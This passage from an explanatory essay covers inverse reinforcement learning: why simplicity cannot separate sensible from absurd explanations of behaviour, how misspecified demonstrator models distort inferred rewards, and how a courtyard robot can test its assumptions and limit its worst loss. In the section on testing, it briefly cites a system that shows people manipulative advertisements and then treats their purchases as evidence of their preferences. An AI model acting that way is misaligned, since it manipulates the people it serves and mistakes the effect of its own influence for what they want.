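Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Each absurd explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the man's behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than that. They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't remove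 the problem.

The weakest step is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer, which is presented as a conjecture. The shortest way to reproduce a person's behaviour may be to describe their real goals and biases, however long that description is. But another part of the argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible explanation and use a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is about as long. Simplicity therefore gives the robot almost no reason to think that the man dislikes walking on grass, rather than that he loves it and always acts against his own preferences.

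The robot needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share many of these, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The assumptions can be fairly modest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, start by assuming that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They then try two further assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, which excludes the man who always defeats himself. The other is that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so it can use those to learn how the person plans and then infer their rewards in the rest.

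For example, suppose the robot knows that a second lawn is open to everyone. A literal man would cross it about half the time. If the man it is watching goes round it ten times in a row, the robot can be 99% sure that he keeps to the pavement whatever the rule is, and that his walks past the first lawn are no evidence that grass is forbidden there.

In simulated navigation tasks, learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model did better. Outside assumptions can therefore make the inference possible, but they did not make it reliable in this study. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

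### Which modelling errors do harm?

Every demonstrator model is somewhat wrong, so an engineer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for the standard models by comparing the inferred reward function with the true one. Their strict test requires the two to rank all possible behaviour in the same order, while a weaker test requires only that they agree on the best behaviour.

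| Learner's model | Best behaviour is still right if | Whole ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | The demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only the temperature is wrong |
| Perfect | No error is safe | Never, even if the model is right |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on variety is wrong |

The *maximum causal entropy* model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. All these results are for unlimited data.

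The noisy-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. If a walker strays onto forbidden grass one time in eight, his slips don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action is his most common one in every situation. The theorem also requires every action to happen sometimes, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that many reasonable algorithms should work without this condition.

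The condition can fail when departures are deliberate. It fails for a concealer who refuses every shortcut, because that regularly means taking a worse route. It also fails for a teacher who always crosses allowed grass when the pavement is just as good. With enough data, a literal robot would conclude that she prefers grass, unless no reward function on its list favors grass.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the transitions. Suppose a walker passes a bench one step away and goes on to a gate five steps away, which the robot knows is worth 10 points. If his discount factor is 0.9, the bench could be worth up to 6.6 points to him. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.5 concludes that the bench is worth at most 0.6. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Restricting the candidate reward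 functions can help. If each one rewards only a single step, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best.

Those tests treat even a small difference as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the demonstrator model can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

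For example, at a temperature of 1, a walker with a 2-point penalty for crossing forbidden grass crosses it 12% of the time. If he is more careful when a robot is watching and crosses only 1% of the time, the robot infers a penalty of 4.6 points. It will then refuse a shortcut across the grass that saves 4 points, although taking it would leave him 2 points better off.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

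A person's behaviour can also change while the robot watches because the person is still learning the task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated this in a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two places that could each be worth 0 to 4 points, which gave 25 candidate reward functions, all equally likely at the start. One kind of demonstrator knew the grid from the start but was careless, while another learned it by trial and error.

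When the learner assumed the wrong kind of demonstrator, the true reward function still had a probability of just over 4% after 181 demonstrations, averaged over 150 runs, whichever way the assumption was wrong. Exactly how the demonstrator learned mattered less than whether the demonstrator was learning at all. The simulated learning rule had a parameter between 0 and 1, and when its true value was 0.5, assuming any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

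A beginner can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so she presses either one and reveals nothing. A beginner doesn't know this, so if she gets an apple from the left button and presses it again, she reveals that she likes apples. *Human irrationality* (2021) found something similar with biased demonstrators in a grid world. A rational demonstrator always headed for the larger reward, whereas a short-sighted one took a smaller reward nearby if it was worth anything at all, so its choice revealed whether the smaller reward had any value.

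The wrong assumption did the most harm when applied to the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan see this as a good reason to let people practise before recording them, as is common. Their demonstrators were all simulated, so real beginners may be harder to model.

### Four checks, in order

The easiest check is for the robot to predict behaviour it hasn't learned from. Suppose it has estimated a 2-point penalty and a temperature of 1, and therefore expects about 88 of the next 100 walkers to keep to the pavement. If 99 do, something is wrong, because the probability of a result that extreme under the model is less than 1 in 20,000. The robot must set its estimates before looking at the new walks. Otherwise it could remove the mismatch by raising the penalty to 4.6.

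A model that fails this check needs changing, but one that passes may still be wrong. The three absurd explanations of the man on the pavement would all pass. Milli and Dragan's example of the nine people on three routes also shows that a model that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring intent.

The next test is to change the situation or the stakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who is playing against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and call because his confidence has convinced her that his hand is even stronger. Her call fits both of these opposite goals, but her choice when she knows Bob's cards would show which one she has.

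In the courtyard, the robot can wait until crossing the grass would save the man 4 points' worth of time. Suppose that any penalty for crossing would outweigh this saving, and that only one concealer in five would give up 4 points to hide the rule. If grass is allowed, literal people and most concealers will now cross, and only 2% of people will stay on the pavement. So if the man stays on the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, which is lower than any number of ordinary walks could bring it.

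Such a test can go wrong if the person realises it is a test, as with the poacher who fakes his responses. It can also create the behaviour it is meant to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product.

The third check is to look for evidence that the demonstrator doesn't control. The second lawn helps detect habits and biases, but a concealer who knows that the rule for that lawn is public has nothing to hide there, so he can cross it freely. He has less influence over the caretaker's written rules, recordings from before anyone knew about the robot, or a track worn into the grass by hundreds of other people. After his five walks, an observation that is 2.5 times as likely if walking on the grass is forbidden as if it is allowed would lower the probability that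 it is allowed from 11% to 4.9%.

If the demonstrator is a machine, an engineer may be able to read its program. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions of Alice as code. One calls when her cards are likely to win, and the other calls when Bob's behaviour suggests that she will lose. Both versions call in this hand, but an engineer can tell their goals apart by reading the code, provided that variables such as "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest. It is much harder to establish what the variables in a human brain or a neural network represent.

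The last step is to refit the reward function under every demonstrator model that is still plausible, including models with different discount factors and beliefs about the transitions. An engineer who has a valid upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal can also use the method of Kim and colleagues, which needs no detailed model of how people choose. They prove that the error of maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods can fail to shrink below a fixed size, even on data for which their own method's guaranteed error bound is arbitrarily small.

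### Proceed, limit the worst loss, ask or abstain

If all the plausible models of the demonstrator lead to the same action, the robot can act without deciding which model is right. For example, it can do this when it only has to choose between two equally long routes for itself.

Turning people back is a harder decision. Suppose turning them back loses 19 points if the lawn is open, and leaving them alone loses 1 point if it is closed. These losses explain the owner's 5% limit, because when the chance that the lawn is open is 5%, both actions have an expected loss of 0.95 points. The robot can also ask the owner, who knows the rule, but interrupting her always loses 0.7 points. The table gives the expected loss from each action after the man's five walks.

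| Assumed demonstrator | P(allowed) | Turn people back | Leave them alone | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Literal | 3.0% | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Careless literal (12% slips) | 5.6% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Literal, with a 10% chance of a concealer | 11.4% | 2.16 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Concealer | 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Each of the three actions is best under at least one model. If the robot had good probabilities for the models, it could average over the rows. Without them, it can find the largest expected loss in each column and choose the action for which this is smallest. Here that action is asking the owner, with a largest expected loss of 0.70 points. If she is away, the robot should leave people alone, because its largest expected loss is then 1 point, compared with 9.5 for turning them back.

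This rule can be too cautious, since one far-fetched model is enough to determine the choice. It also needs a limited list of reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about what happens without one. Let the *regret* of a policy π under a reward function $R$ be how much less it earns than the best policy would. Then for any policy,

$$\max_R \text{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R} \text{Regret}(\pi', R)$$

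If every reward function is possible, even the most cautious policy risks at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer. Caution helps the courtyard robot only because its owner has already ruled out some possibilities, such as visitors enjoying being turned back.

If the robot asks about the rule, it should ask someone it has independent reason to trust. The man on the pavement would be a poor choice, because if he is hiding the rule, he can also lie about it.

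Abstaining isn't always safe either. In the lawn example, leaving people alone does little harm because a few extra footsteps barely damage the grass. But if a security robot does nothing until it determines whether a visitor is a courier or a burglar, the contents of the storeroom may be stolen. It might do better to send a guard to greet the visitor, since this wouldn't offend a courier but would still make a burglary harder.

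### Crossing demonstrators with learners

Before using a robot that learns this way, an engineer should test it with demonstrators who don't fit its assumption. Milli and Dragan tested robots built for literal demonstrators and robots built for teaching demonstrators with both kinds of people, and Giles and Chan did the same with experts and beginners. Both studies scored how well the learner inferred the reward function. A robot that will act should instead be scored on how well its behaviour does under the true reward, because some errors in a reward function are harmless and others are disastrous.

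The next table applies such a test to the lawn. Walking on the grass is allowed in half of the courtyards. In each courtyard, the robot sees one person take five walks, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Any step on the grass convinces all three robots that walking there is allowed. The figures are average losses from an additional calculation.

| Actual demonstrator | Robot assumes a literal person | Robot allows a 10% chance of a concealer | Robot assumes a concealer |
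|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Concealer | 9.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

An engineer who tested the robots only with literal people and teachers would choose the one in the first column. It scores 0.06 points higher than the robot that allows for a concealer when the person is literal, but 8.8 points lower when the person is a concealer. If everyone is either literal or a concealer, the first robot is the better choice only when fewer than about 0.7% of people are concealers.

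A full test also needs rows for people who exaggerate to get a robot that suits them, planted recordings, beginners, and at least one kind of demonstrator that no learner in the test has a model for. Within each kind, the engineer should vary how careless people are and how much they would give up to mislead the robot, as Giles and Chan did with their learning rule. The columns should include a robot that may ask or abstain, with a realistic loss each time it does, since otherwise a robot that always asks would look perfect.

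Simulated demonstrators are useful for finding faults early, but they follow their models more closely than people do. In Milli and Dragan's study, the robot designed to assume that the demonstrator was teaching did better with simulated teachers but lost that advantage with real ones. For the final test, the engineer could pay some participants according to how well the robot learns and others according to how badly it does, and tell the second group how the robot works.

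The test also needs enough runs to catch rare mistakes. With literal people, the robot in the first column wrongly turns visitors back in one run out of 64, when someone happens to take the pavement five times even though the lawn is open. A test with 20 runs would miss this mistake almost three-quarters of the time.
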